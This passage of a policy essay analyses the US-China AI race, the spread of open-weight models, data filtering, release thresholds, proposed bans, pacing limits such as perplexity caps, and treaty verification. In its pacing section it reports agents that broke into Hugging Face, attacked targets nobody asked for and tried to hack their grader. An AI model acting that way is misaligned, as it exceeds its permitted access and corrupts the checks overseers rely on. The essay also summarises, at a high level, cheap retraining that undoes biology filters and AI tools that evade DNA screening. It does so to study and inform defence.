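The case for leading is strongest for capabilities that have not yet spread, because whoever reaches them first can choose between warning defenders and attacking. A government that answers to courts, journalists and voters is more likely to choose well, and people in Taiwan have particular reason to care which government gets there first. But elections don't guarantee restraint. The attempt to keep Fable from foreigners also shut out the citizens of allied democracies.

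Graylin points out that the loudest supporters of the race to AGI are AI companies and their investors, who want lighter regulation and more government money. Their interest doesn't make the argument about values wrong, but it may explain why they so often pair that argument with a demand for fewer rules. The demand doesn't follow from the argument. If an American lead is preferable because American institutions hold power to account, then freeing AI companies from those institutions' oversight weakens the reason for preferring it.

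### What deserves the word "race", and what justifies a risk

The word "race" fits best where finishing even slightly behind is a large disadvantage. Finding software flaws is like this, because the first side to find one can fix it or exploit it before the other knows. Winning foreign developers is partly like this, since early users may build skills and software around one country's models. Military use of AI is a long rivalry in which relative strength matters but no single moment decides the outcome. The spread of AI through the economy hardly resembles a race, because a country that adopts AI five years late still gets most of the benefit afterwards.

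A rivalry can be real without justifying risks to safety. Suppose that skipping a precaution would definitely bring some advantage but would also add a small chance of catastrophe. One way to set a limit is to ask how many years of the advantage a government would give up to avoid the catastrophe:

highest acceptable added risk = years the advantage lasts ÷ years of it worth giving up

If the answer is 100 years, chosen only for illustration, the limits are:

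| How long the advantage lasts | Highest acceptable added risk |
|---|---|
| 5 months | 0.4% |
| 2 years | 2% |
| 20 years | 20% |

As dangerous capabilities spread, an advantage in models lasts less time and so justifies less risk. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang feared that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI. If people would give up 100 years of being ahead to avoid that catastrophe, such a risk would make sense only for an advantage lasting at least ten years, far longer than a lead of a few months. If the catastrophe were human extinction, most people would give up far more than 100 years, and the acceptable risk would be smaller still.

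The formula treats every month of an advantage as equally valuable, which is wrong in wartime. Five months of superiority during a war over Taiwan could matter more than decades of it in peace. This is the strongest argument for taking a risk, but it holds only if the army can use a new model within those five months. If Graylin's account of the Iran campaign is right, the Pentagon could not. A laboratory that skipped safety tests to finish a model five months early would have gained the army nothing while certification took a year. Faster certification would have helped more. It has its own dangers, such as approving a system that picks the wrong targets, but commanders can withdraw a faulty targeting system, which may not be possible with an AI that has escaped human control.

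Rushing safety work helps even less in the other contests. Ugandan developers chose models that were cheap and ran on phones, and the benefits of AI spreading through an economy take decades to arrive. The Stimson Center argues that public trust helps determine whether AI spreads through an economy at all, so a serious accident could slow the adoption that a country was rushing to achieve.

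## Whether the spread can be slowed or stopped

Nobody can recall models that people have already downloaded. But a model that a company is still training doesn't have to spread, because the company can keep the weights private, or its government can order it to.

Governments have far more power over closed models than over open-weight ones. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes how the US Commerce Department required a licence for any foreign user of Fable 5 or Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both models off because it could not check every user's nationality in real time. The order was clumsy, but it worked because Anthropic controlled all access to the models. Anthropic could not have cut off people who had already downloaded the weights.

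Repairs may not reach models that people have already downloaded, and attackers have no reason to install a corrected version. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that a company can correct a closed model for all its users at once, while a corrected open-weight model helps only if people choose to install it.

Some published models may become less dangerous over time. A model that is good at hacking is a threat only while the software it attacks has flaws it can find, so models from 2026 will be less of a threat if defenders use better ones to fix those flaws. Instructions for making a pathogen do not go out of date in the same way.

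### Removing dangerous material from training

A developer that publishes a model can try to keep it from learning dangerous skills by leaving some material out of its training. Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company noticed the model getting better at exploiting software flaws during its later training. Moonshot traced the improvement to security-related text in the training data and security tasks among the model's practice problems. It removed both from the training of the version it planned to publish, but kept general coding tasks.

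Moonshot also trained a version without these cuts and compared the two on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the core of the Linux operating system. Each model received the program, its source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to run its own code on the target. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also gives Moonshot's results for two other open-weight models.

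| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

The cuts doubled the model's failure rate over three attempts, from 9.5% to 19%, but reversed only about a sixth of its improvement over Kimi K3. An attacker might make up the difference by trying more times. If every task were equally hard and each attempt independent, the released model would solve 94% of the tasks in five attempts, more than the uncut version solved in three. Real tasks vary in difficulty, and the released model may never solve some of them, so an attacker would probably need more than two extra attempts.

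DeepSeek's model gives a better reason to think the cuts mattered. As released, Kimi K3.1 Pro did not raise the best score among these open-weight models, but the uncut version would have raised it by almost five points. Moonshot says it does not want open-weight models to extend the frontier of hacking ability, and that K3.1 Pro is still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. This rule gives defenders some time to prepare, but it sets no upper limit, because the level it allows rises whenever closed models improve.

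Beam's developers also leave hacking material out of training, including malware code and collections of working attacks. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes the model as "competent but clearly bounded" on 50 hacking challenges. Without a version trained on that material for comparison, nobody can tell how much leaving it out limited the model's performance.

Filtering has had more success with knowledge of biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, leaving documents about dangerous biology out of the training data for some of them. They used a list of keywords to flag suspicious documents, which they either dropped or passed to a small AI model for a second check. The filtering took less than 1% as much computing as the training. The filtered models did no better than chance on one test of knowledge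 related to biological weapons, and they did as well as the unfiltered models in unrelated subjects.

The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on relevant scientific text. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. When developers had previously tried to suppress knowledge in finished models, further training usually restored it within a few hundred steps.

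However, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that the training needed to undo the *Deep Ignorance* filter would cost less than $100 for someone who already had suitable data and knew how to train a model. They also tested filtering on models that learn patterns in proteins much as chatbots learn patterns in text. Leaving viral proteins out of the training data made the models, especially the larger ones, worse at predicting those proteins but barely affected their predictions of other proteins. Further training on the missing proteins restored almost all the lost ability and cost no more than about $80, even for the largest model.

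*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) disputes the original result more directly, arguing that missing information cannot by itself guarantee that a model will be slow to relearn. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) are more hopeful in *DETER*. They filtered the data and also trained a model to be bad at predicting medical text, their stand-in for dangerous knowledge. A one-billion-weight model trained this way needed over 20 times as much further training to catch up with an unfiltered model as a model trained with filtering alone did.

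Undoing a filter would probably cost more in the largest models. The largest model that Maiwald and colleagues tested had almost five times as many weights as the second largest, and undoing its filter took three to six times as much computing. They estimate that one training run on a *Deep Ignorance* model costs roughly $50. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many weights, so if the cost rose in proportion to the number of weights, a run would cost about $20,000. This estimate is rough because the experiments used far smaller models and Kimi K3 uses only some of its weights on each piece of text. An organised group could afford that sum, but it would deter most individuals.

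Only one group has to retrain an open-weight model to restore an ability that a filter removed. That group can publish the retrained model, and everyone else can then download it for free. A filter therefore delays the spread of the ability only until someone is both able to undo the filter and willing to share the result.

Filtering also fails if the user supplies the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could answer questions about dangerous biology when given a passage containing the answer. Also suppressing the ability in the finished model helped, but none of their safeguards withstood further training combined with supplied text. They point out that a person who can find the right passage may not need the model much. This is more reassuring for simple facts than for a long project, where the model might help by connecting many passages.

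The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists other drawbacks, including high costs, filtering errors and damage to the quality of the remaining data. Researchers are working on some of these. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) proposes removing only the dangerous pieces of a document, so that a developer can still use the rest. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes methods that produce versions of a model with and without a given ability from a single training run. A company could then offer the full version to vetted defenders through its own service and publish only the version without the ability.

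### Testing before release

A company that cannot make a model safe to publish can keep it closed. To decide, it needs to test the model and set a threshold above which it will not release the weights.

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* uses "red lines" for unacceptable outcomes and "yellow lines" for early warnings that should lead to stricter precautions. For open-weight models, it calls for a separate margin of safety based on where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it would enable them to do, and how well society could cope. The framework says nobody has yet set out thresholds specifically for open-weight models.

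*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) points out that two equally capable models may call for different decisions, for example if people can already get a substitute for one of them. A threshold based only on capability would miss this difference. OpenAI considered substitutes when it tested its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b before releasing it in August 2025. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical biology knowledge relevant to weapons. But open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well, so publishing another one seemed to add little danger.

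This reasoning is sound for a single release but can fail over a series. Suppose every company publishes only models that score at most two points above the best open-weight model already available. Each release adds little, but after ten the best score could be 20 points higher. A fixed threshold avoids this problem, but once somebody publishes a model above it, other companies add little safety by holding back theirs.

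Özcan and colleagues described this weakness in 2025, writing that one company could freely publish a model that another considered too dangerous to release. They propose several levels of access, with more openness for models that developers can show are safe. Government testers could check developers' safety claims. The American and British institutes have already tested Kimi K3, and NIST, which houses the American institute, reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. But neither institute can prevent a company in Beijing from publishing a model.

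### Protecting closed models

Withholding weights achieves less if competitors can distil the model or steal it. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic introduced new defences against distillation in October 2026. One stops users from editing earlier parts of a conversation, which makes it harder to extract the model's reasoning. On 16 November, the US government restricted remote access to advanced American chips (ABC News, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, 2026). This could limit how much computing power Chinese companies can rent abroad.

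These measures make it more expensive to catch up. They do not affect what a company publishes after it has caught up, and nobody has measured how many months of delay they add. If Toner is right that distillation is not the main reason Chinese developers follow so closely, ending it completely would not stop most of the spread. Better security against theft is easier to justify, because the theft of a frontier model could eliminate the whole preparation window at once.

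Some proposals would increase distillation instead. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) suggests that closed-model companies sell American open-weight developers the right to train on their models' answers. That might help American developers compete with Chinese ones, but it would shorten the time before anyone could download a model comparable to the closed ones.

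### The American debate over bans

Kimi K3's release in July 2026 led officials in Washington to consider restricting Chinese open-weight models. The Commerce Department had already looked into putting several Chinese laboratories on its Entity List, which would have required Americans to get a licence to access their technology. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), citing Axios, reported that officials were now considering limits on government purchases and security warnings that would discourage companies from using the models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions were "on the table", according to Lawfare. Other proposals would make companies liable for hosting Chinese models.

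By mid-October the government had neither listed the laboratories over distillation nor banned open-weight models. Zhou describes the American response as a mixture of technical defences, limits on government purchases and support for American competitors.

More than 230 companies and organisations opposed broad restrictions on open-weight models in an open letter dated 24 July, published by Microsoft as *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories include OpenAI, Google, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia, but not Anthropic. They concede that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they say defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They also defend distillation as a normal technique and want the law to target only unlawful copying.

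Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) explains that Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 after the July break-in because Claude Opus and Fable had refused much of the investigation. Their safeguards treated analysing an attack like carrying one out. The refusals are good evidence that safeguards can get in defenders' way, but weaker evidence that the public needs the weights, because a company can also give vetted defenders a closed model with fewer restrictions, as Anthropic has since done. However, vetting takes time, and an organisation may not have completed it before it is attacked.

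The signatories also compare open-weight models with open-source software, which outsiders can inspect and repair. The comparison holds for flaws that harm the user, who wants them repaired, but it fails for a model that helps attackers, because they can keep using the unrepaired copy.

Many of the signatories have money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that run open-weight models, and Microsoft and Amazon rent out computers to run them on. Closed-model companies have the opposite interest, since a ban would remove some of their cheapest competitors.

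Brookings also warns that banning Chinese models would invite retaliation, and compares such a ban to American tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which it says raised prices at home while Chinese companies took over markets abroad. It finds little or no evidence for the alleged threat to national security. That dismisses the hacking tests too readily, but the tests don't support a ban on Chinese models in particular, because an American hospital that stops using Kimi is no safer from a criminal abroad who has downloaded it.

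The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, wants American companies to release more open-weight models. The leading laboratories have asked Congress for an antitrust exemption so that they can cooperate against security threats. In the institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026), Gupta, Fuller and Speer propose granting the exemption only to companies that regularly publish open-weight models after the models pass independent risk evaluations. Their plan would add a safety check that most current releases lack, but a fixed release schedule would put pressure on the evaluators whenever a model was due and had not passed.

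Others want stricter controls without a complete ban. According to a commentary in Tech Policy Press, a ban is "a terrible idea," but the industry campaign went too far because developers of open-weight models should still have to reduce foreseeable risks to an acceptable level. Just Security, a law and policy website, favors judging models one by one. It argues that export controls on open-weight models would end open access by forcing developers to check who their users are, and would do little about misuse inside the United States.

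Another argument against open weights is economic. The policy analyst Dean Ball claims that open-weight models are "inherently decelerationist" because they discourage investment in frontier models, though Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) disputes this. If Ball is right, open-weight models spread existing capabilities faster but delay new ones. Someone who wants to win the race would count the delay against open weights, but someone worried about how little time defenders have might not.

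### What Beijing might do

American restrictions would not apply to the strongest open-weight models, because Chinese companies publish them. In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping praised open source but also called for controls. Some observers took the praise as a promise that the releases would continue, but Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Chinese policy routinely gives development and security equal weight. Webster thinks the government had not yet decided how to balance them in this case.

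There are signs that China might restrict releases. Its government has discussed limits on overseas access with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai (The Straits Times, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models*, 2026). The talks covered both open and closed models, according to *China Could Restrict Global Access to Alibaba and ByteDance AI Models* (2026), which relays a Reuters report. Officials also considered making the leak or theft of AI technology a national security offence. The limits might apply only to future models, and might never take effect. Analysts have warned that a change could come soon (Shen, *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models*, 2026).

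In October the Chinese government surprised developers by proposing new export controls. Columnist Catherine Thorbecke thinks Beijing is making clear that it can cut off the supply of open models, but is not doing so now (*No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, The Straits Times, 2026). There is reason for some caution about predicting a ban. Webster points out that observers have expected one since DeepSeek's success in January 2025, and Chinese companies have kept publishing models.

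Beijing's motives seem at least partly competitive. Treating leaks as a national security offence protects valuable technology from foreigners, whether or not it is dangerous. But the effect on the spread of AI would be much the same as if the motive were safety. A company can't put a file on a public website for Chinese users alone, so an export control on a model's weights would in practice stop the company from publishing them at all.

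### Why one country cannot do it alone

By Raschka's measure in December 2026, the strongest Chinese open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed models, and the strongest American one was about six months behind. These figures allow a rough estimate of what each country could achieve by stopping its companies from publishing model weights. The table assumes that a third country would need nine months, an invented figure, and that defences also take nine months.

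| Who stops publishing | Months until anyone can download a comparable model | Months of exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 3 | 6 |
| The United States only | 3 | 6 |
| China only | 6 | 3 |
| Both | 9 | 0 |

An American ban on publication would not help defenders, because people would download the Chinese model instead. Just Security similarly argues that closing American open-weight development would probably not slow China and would steer the rest of the world towards Chinese models. A Chinese ban would halve the exposure, and only a joint ban would end it. These estimates could change once a ban was in force. After a Chinese ban, for example, American developers might slow down without Chinese models to learn from, or speed up because they had gained Chinese developers' customers.

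Restraint would be most useful from China, but China also has the most to lose from it, because its companies rely on free models to win customers abroad. If the United States asked China to stop publishing them, it would be asking China to give up an advantage while giving up little itself. Hedlin expects China to see such a request as a pretext for holding back Chinese AI unless the United States had frontier open-weight models of its own to restrict. He therefore wants the US government to commit tens of billions of dollars to buying safe and capable ones. That might make a deal fairer, but if no deal followed, the purchases would have sped up the spread.

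*Who Does Withholding Delay?* reports that OpenAI told the Senate in 2023 that it favoured testing and licensing the most capable models, and warned that such rules would need international coordination to work. Companies within a country also need to coordinate, since a single developer that refuses to hold back can undo the restraint of all the others.

Even an agreement between the United States and China would only delay the spread of any given capability, because as training gets cheaper, companies in more countries will be able to build and publish comparable models. A delay is still useful if defenders use the time to prepare, and it is easier to arrange while only a few companies can build the most advanced models.

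Under a US-China ban on publishing dangerous models, both governments would notice a breach quickly, because a company that publishes a model wants people to know about it. Publication is therefore easier to monitor than secret training, though the two sides would still have to agree on which models were too dangerous to release. Reversing a breach would be harder than detecting it. A country can demand that its rival destroy forbidden missiles, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

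## What a humanity-level approach would require

A joint ban on publishing dangerous models would be part of a larger arrangement. A humanity-level approach judges AI policy by its risks and benefits to all people, rather than by one country's position relative to another. Company heads have started to talk this way. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published by OpenAI in November 2026, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, look at AI through three lenses, "commercial, national, and human". Hardly anyone objects to the human lens until it conflicts with the national one, and few people who use this language say what governments would then have to do differently.

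### Counting everyone's risk

A government that wants to win asks whether a policy moves it further ahead of its rival. A humanity-level test asks whether the policy lowers the total chance of catastrophe, whoever causes it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an American developer has a 2% chance of losing control of a dangerous AI, a Chinese developer has the same chance, and there is a 3% chance that somebody uses AI to cause a catastrophe on purpose. If these risks are independent:

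chance of at least one catastrophe = 1 − (0.98 × 0.98 × 0.97) = 6.8%

| Illustrative policy | American accident | Chinese accident | Misuse | At least one | US lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 2% | 2% | 3% | 6.8% | Unchanged |
| The US cuts safety work and China follows | 3% | 3% | 3% | 8.7% | Perhaps longer |
| The US gives China a better safety method | 2% | 1% | 3% | 5.9% | Perhaps shorter |

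Someone who cares only about the US lead over China would cut safety work, but someone who counts total risk would share safety methods with China. Even an entirely selfish American government might do so, because it too would suffer if China lost control of an AI.

This reasoning is older than the AI debate. In 1982 an international commission chaired by the Swedish politician Olof Palme published *Common Security*. Its members included a former US secretary of state and a senior Soviet adviser. The report argued that nuclear-armed rivals could no longer make themselves safe at each other's expense, because no amount of weapons spending could stop either from destroying the other. The argument rested on each side's own interests, so it did not require them to like each other.

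The test has two weaknesses. First, nobody can measure the percentages in the table, so governments would have to track things they can count, such as how many months people stay exposed to a new capability or what share of hospitals have installed the latest security fixes. Second, a reasonable test has to count lost freedom and lost cures as well as disasters. A dictatorship that controlled all the world's computers might have few accidents while denying people freedom. Delay also harms people who need cures. Dario Amodei, who wants a slowdown, writes that his own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

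### What a treaty can still control

The spread of dangerous capabilities is a problem for supporters of cooperation as well as supporters of racing. If beating China can't make the United States safe because anyone can download a dangerous model, then a treaty between the two countries that forbids people to have that model can't make them safe either, for the same reason.

Nuclear weapons look like a counterexample. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them within about a decade, and today nine do. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, deserves part of the credit, but it had help from the material. Making a bomb takes uranium or plutonium, which inspectors can weigh. They compare a plant's books with its stores:

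material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Stealing eight kilograms of plutonium, the amount the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) treats as enough for a bomb, leaves the stock eight kilograms short, but copying a model's weights leaves the original in place. The thief can then make a thousand more copies. Rendall and colleagues make a similar point about the balance of power. Governments can count planes and missiles, but they have no comparable way to count AI, and their estimates of what it can do are often wrong.

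Advanced chips are the closest thing AI has to enriched uranium because they are physical, few factories can make them, and a large number of them in one place uses a conspicuous amount of electricity. A treaty can therefore partly control who builds new frontier models, which takes huge numbers of chips, but it can do almost nothing to stop people from copying old ones. What it can do about a capability depends on how far that capability has already spread.

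| State of the capability | What denying access can do | What else reduces the harm |
|---|---|---|
| In models people can download | Almost nothing | Software fixes, DNA screening, plans for recovery |
| Only in closed models | Delay publication and theft | Giving defenders access first |
| Not yet built | Postpone or prevent it | Preparing defences before it arrives |

Limits belong in the lower rows and resilience, meaning the ability to withstand and recover from attacks, in the top one. Without limits, new capabilities keep arriving faster than hospitals and software maintainers can adapt, but limits alone only postpone the harm.

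The lower rows also need separate limits on building and publishing models. Suppose the leading developers all agreed to stop at a certain level for a year, while open-weight developers trailed them by five months. After about five months, anyone could download a model at the agreed level. Nothing more dangerous would follow until the limit rose, which would help defenders a good deal, but they would no longer have better models than attackers. To preserve that advantage, governments would have to set the publishing limit below the building limit. The five-month estimate is somewhat pessimistic, because the followers might take longer without new frontier models to learn from.

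### Who has to take part

A limit on building frontier models would need only a few countries to join at first. Epoch AI estimates that the United States and China hold about 82% of the AI computing power acquired worldwide since 2022. If both accepted a limit, nobody else could soon overtake them, but more countries would gradually have to join as training became cheaper.

The best-known current plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), addresses China last. It gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI has been improving much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it now helps to build its successors. The second is the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the program that was grading them. Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm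 with the same faults could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

The plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, so that they can check its training as well as its finished models.
2. Companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where competition law gets in the way.
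3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei expects an extra year or two to be valuable now because current models are capable enough to study. He writes that slowing down in 2023 to work on alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This explains how the time would be used, but not what Beijing would gain. Amodei says coordinated pacing would work without sacrificing America's lead, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he wants cooperation with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". To Beijing, this looks like a request to slow down while it is behind and short of chips.

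The United States has tried something similar before. In June 1946, when it was the only country with atomic bombs, its representative Bernard Baruch proposed that an international authority control all dangerous nuclear work, from the uranium mine onwards, and that no country be able to veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs banned and destroyed first. Neither side compromised, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. The order of the steps was one reason the plan failed, because the Soviet Union would have had to open itself to inspection while its rival was still armed. There were many other reasons, including Stalin's determination to have a bomb whatever happened.

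Salib and Goldstein (2026) draw the same conclusion about AI in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*. They argue that China will not sign a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They want the United States to be ready to threaten to throttle China's AI, and to use that threat to get a deal that binds both sides. Using the American advantage as a bargaining chip works only if Washington is willing to trade it away, and under Amodei's version Washington would keep it.

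The form of the limit also determines who gains. Suppose the best American model scores 100 on some scale and the best Chinese model scores 90. A speed limit of ten points a year keeps the gap at ten as long as both sides use their full allowance. A common ceiling of 105 stops the United States almost at once and lets China catch up. China therefore has a reason to accept a ceiling, and the United States to prefer a speed limit. A government that judged policies by total risk could accept either form, but one that still wanted to win would reject the only form its rival was likely to sign.

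### A limit that can be measured

Altman and Brockman propose that developers agree on a series of limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. The first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman don't say where it should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

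For a yardstick they back perplexity, an idea of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns from huge amounts of writing. At each point in a text the model assigns a probability to the word or word-fragment that actually comes next. Then:

loss = average of −ln(probability), and perplexity = e^loss

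If a model gives the right answer probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 at three points, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. Lower perplexity is better. Unlike counting chips, measuring perplexity captures gains from using computing power more efficiently, which a limit on computing power would miss. A METR staff member quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that much of the recent acceleration seems to come from such gains.

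Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied within days. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls the measure an excellent research tool and publishes Anthropic's own figures, but finds three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) sets them out. The most serious is that perplexity ignores the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks such as coding and gets feedback on the results. Kaplan compared OpenAI models using a general capability score:

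| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Almost the same as o1 | 127 |
| o1 | Almost the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower (better) than o3 | 137 |
| o3 | Higher (worse) than GPT-4.5 | 149 |

A limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 is more capable. Lorica (2026) attributes much of the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*.

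Kaplan also objects that a developer could raise a model's perplexity without making the model weaker. For example, a developer could take a model with a perplexity of 4 and train it to give the right answer a one-in-a-million chance at one point in every hundred, leaving the rest unchanged. Its perplexity would rise to about 4.5. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme case of a model that never produces the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. Auditors would catch that trick but might miss subtler ones, and for some changes in training method it may be unclear whether anyone has cheated.

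The last drawback is that companies under such a limit would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that behave in ways nobody intended. Anthropic has thousands of practice environments for this training and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would therefore also track a model's overall capability after all training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

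These additions are improvements, but even together they address loss of control of AI better than the spread of dangerous capabilities. A general capability score would not show that Moonshot reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability, so a limit on publishing models needs separate tests of hacking and biology.

Larsen and colleagues warn that if companies are barred from training better models but keep discovering better methods, they will build up a stock of unused progress. A spy or departing employee could take it, and any company that broke the agreement could use it to get ahead quickly. The risk grows the faster ideas spread. They would therefore limit research into pretraining methods too. They still support OpenAI's proposal as it stands, because amending a flawed standard that companies have already adopted is easier than creating one from scratch.

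The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher and colleagues, is much stricter. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban any training run that used more than 10^24 calculations, roughly a twentieth of outside researchers' estimate for GPT-4. People could go on using existing models. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to keep the chips where inspectors could monitor them. Sixteen H100s, the most anyone could run unmonitored, would need about two years at full speed to reach the training limit, since each does at most about 10^15 calculations a second. Scher and colleagues call their thresholds guesses and would leave such details to technical agreements, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty leaves inspection procedures to the IAEA and each country.

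A fixed limit on computing power weakens as methods improve. If the computing needed for a given result halves every nine months, as Pilz and colleagues found for image recognition, then after four years 10^24 calculations would achieve what takes about 40 times as many today, which is twice the estimate for training GPT-4. This is why the draft also restricts research, and why *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) looks for ways to check such restrictions. Candidates for prohibition include methods for spreading training over many small sites, which would make it easier to hide. Banning research is a far bigger step than counting chips. It is still an open question which research should be prohibited, and a badly drawn ban would also stop safety research.

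### Checking compliance

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975 without inspectors, shows that a ban can fail when nobody checks compliance. The Soviet Union had helped to sponsor it, then ran the largest secret biological weapons programme in history. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Moscow blamed bad meat and didn't admit the truth until 1992. Governments later spent six years negotiating an inspection system, but the talks collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it wouldn't catch cheats and would expose commercial and defence secrets.

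Both objections apply to AI. To find out whether a company is gaming its perplexity, auditors have to read its training methods and data, which its competitors and China would most like to have. One partial answer is to run an agreed test on the developer's own machines and share only the score. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily put together a shared set of texts for this. The test would establish how capable declared models are, but not undeclared ones.

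Iraq exploited that gap. It had signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and inspectors regularly visited the sites it had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered a large weapons programme elsewhere. The IAEA then drew up an additional agreement that gives inspectors wider access, including to undeclared sites. Embedded evaluators, whom Anthropic has begun to host, resemble the inspectors of declared sites. They are useful because they can confirm what Anthropic is doing in the offices where they work. To find a hidden project, a government would need chip records, satellite images, electricity data, informers and spies.

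How well this works depends on how long the hidden project takes. If inspectors have the same chance, d, of finding it each month, and it takes m months:

chance that it escapes detection = (1 − d)^m

With a 20% chance of discovery each month, again only for illustration, a project that takes a year has about a 7% chance of finishing unnoticed, compared with 26% for one that takes six months and 64% for one that takes two. Cheaper and faster training therefore makes verification harder as well as shrinking national leads. Governments would do better to start verification while frontier training still needs enormous data centres. However, Rendall and colleagues suggest that advanced AI could help to monitor arms control agreements.

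Both sides would have to trust whoever does the checking. METR is American, and the Chinese government is no more likely to accept its word about Anthropic than the US government is to accept a Shanghai institute's word about Alibaba. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* mentions a technical body with staff from some of the member countries. Governments would find mixed teams more credible, but secrets would be harder to protect, and each country would have to decide how much exposure to accept.

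### Shared defences

Defences against capabilities that have already spread can begin without a treaty, but some depend more than others on everyone taking part.

A software fix does some good wherever people install it. If Brazil updates its hospitals' software and Argentina doesn't, Brazil's hospitals are still safer. A shared programme would mainly have to supply money and people, because flaws are being found faster than they are fixed. Distrust is an obstacle here too. Chinese rules in force since 2021 require companies to report flaws in their products to a government ministry within 48 hours, and American agencies sometimes keep the flaws they discover for their own use. Each government therefore has reason to suspect that the other would exploit a shared flaw before it was fixed. Sending reports directly to the software's maintainers, rather than through either government, would avoid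 part of the problem.

DNA screening needs nearly every supplier to take part. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with sequences from known pathogens, and many do so voluntarily. But if companies with 80% of the market screen their orders, a careful attacker will buy from the other 20%, so the defence is about as good as the laxest supplier the attacker can find. The screening software also needs updating. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that AI protein-design tools could rewrite toxins so that screening software missed them. The team worked with the software's makers on a correction before publishing, but the corrected version still missed about 3% of the designs most likely to work.

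China and the United States could work on both defences without agreeing about superintelligence, export controls or who is ahead, so these are the easiest parts to start with. They are also the parts governments are most likely to neglect, because no government can claim to have won anything by paying for them.

### A share of the benefits

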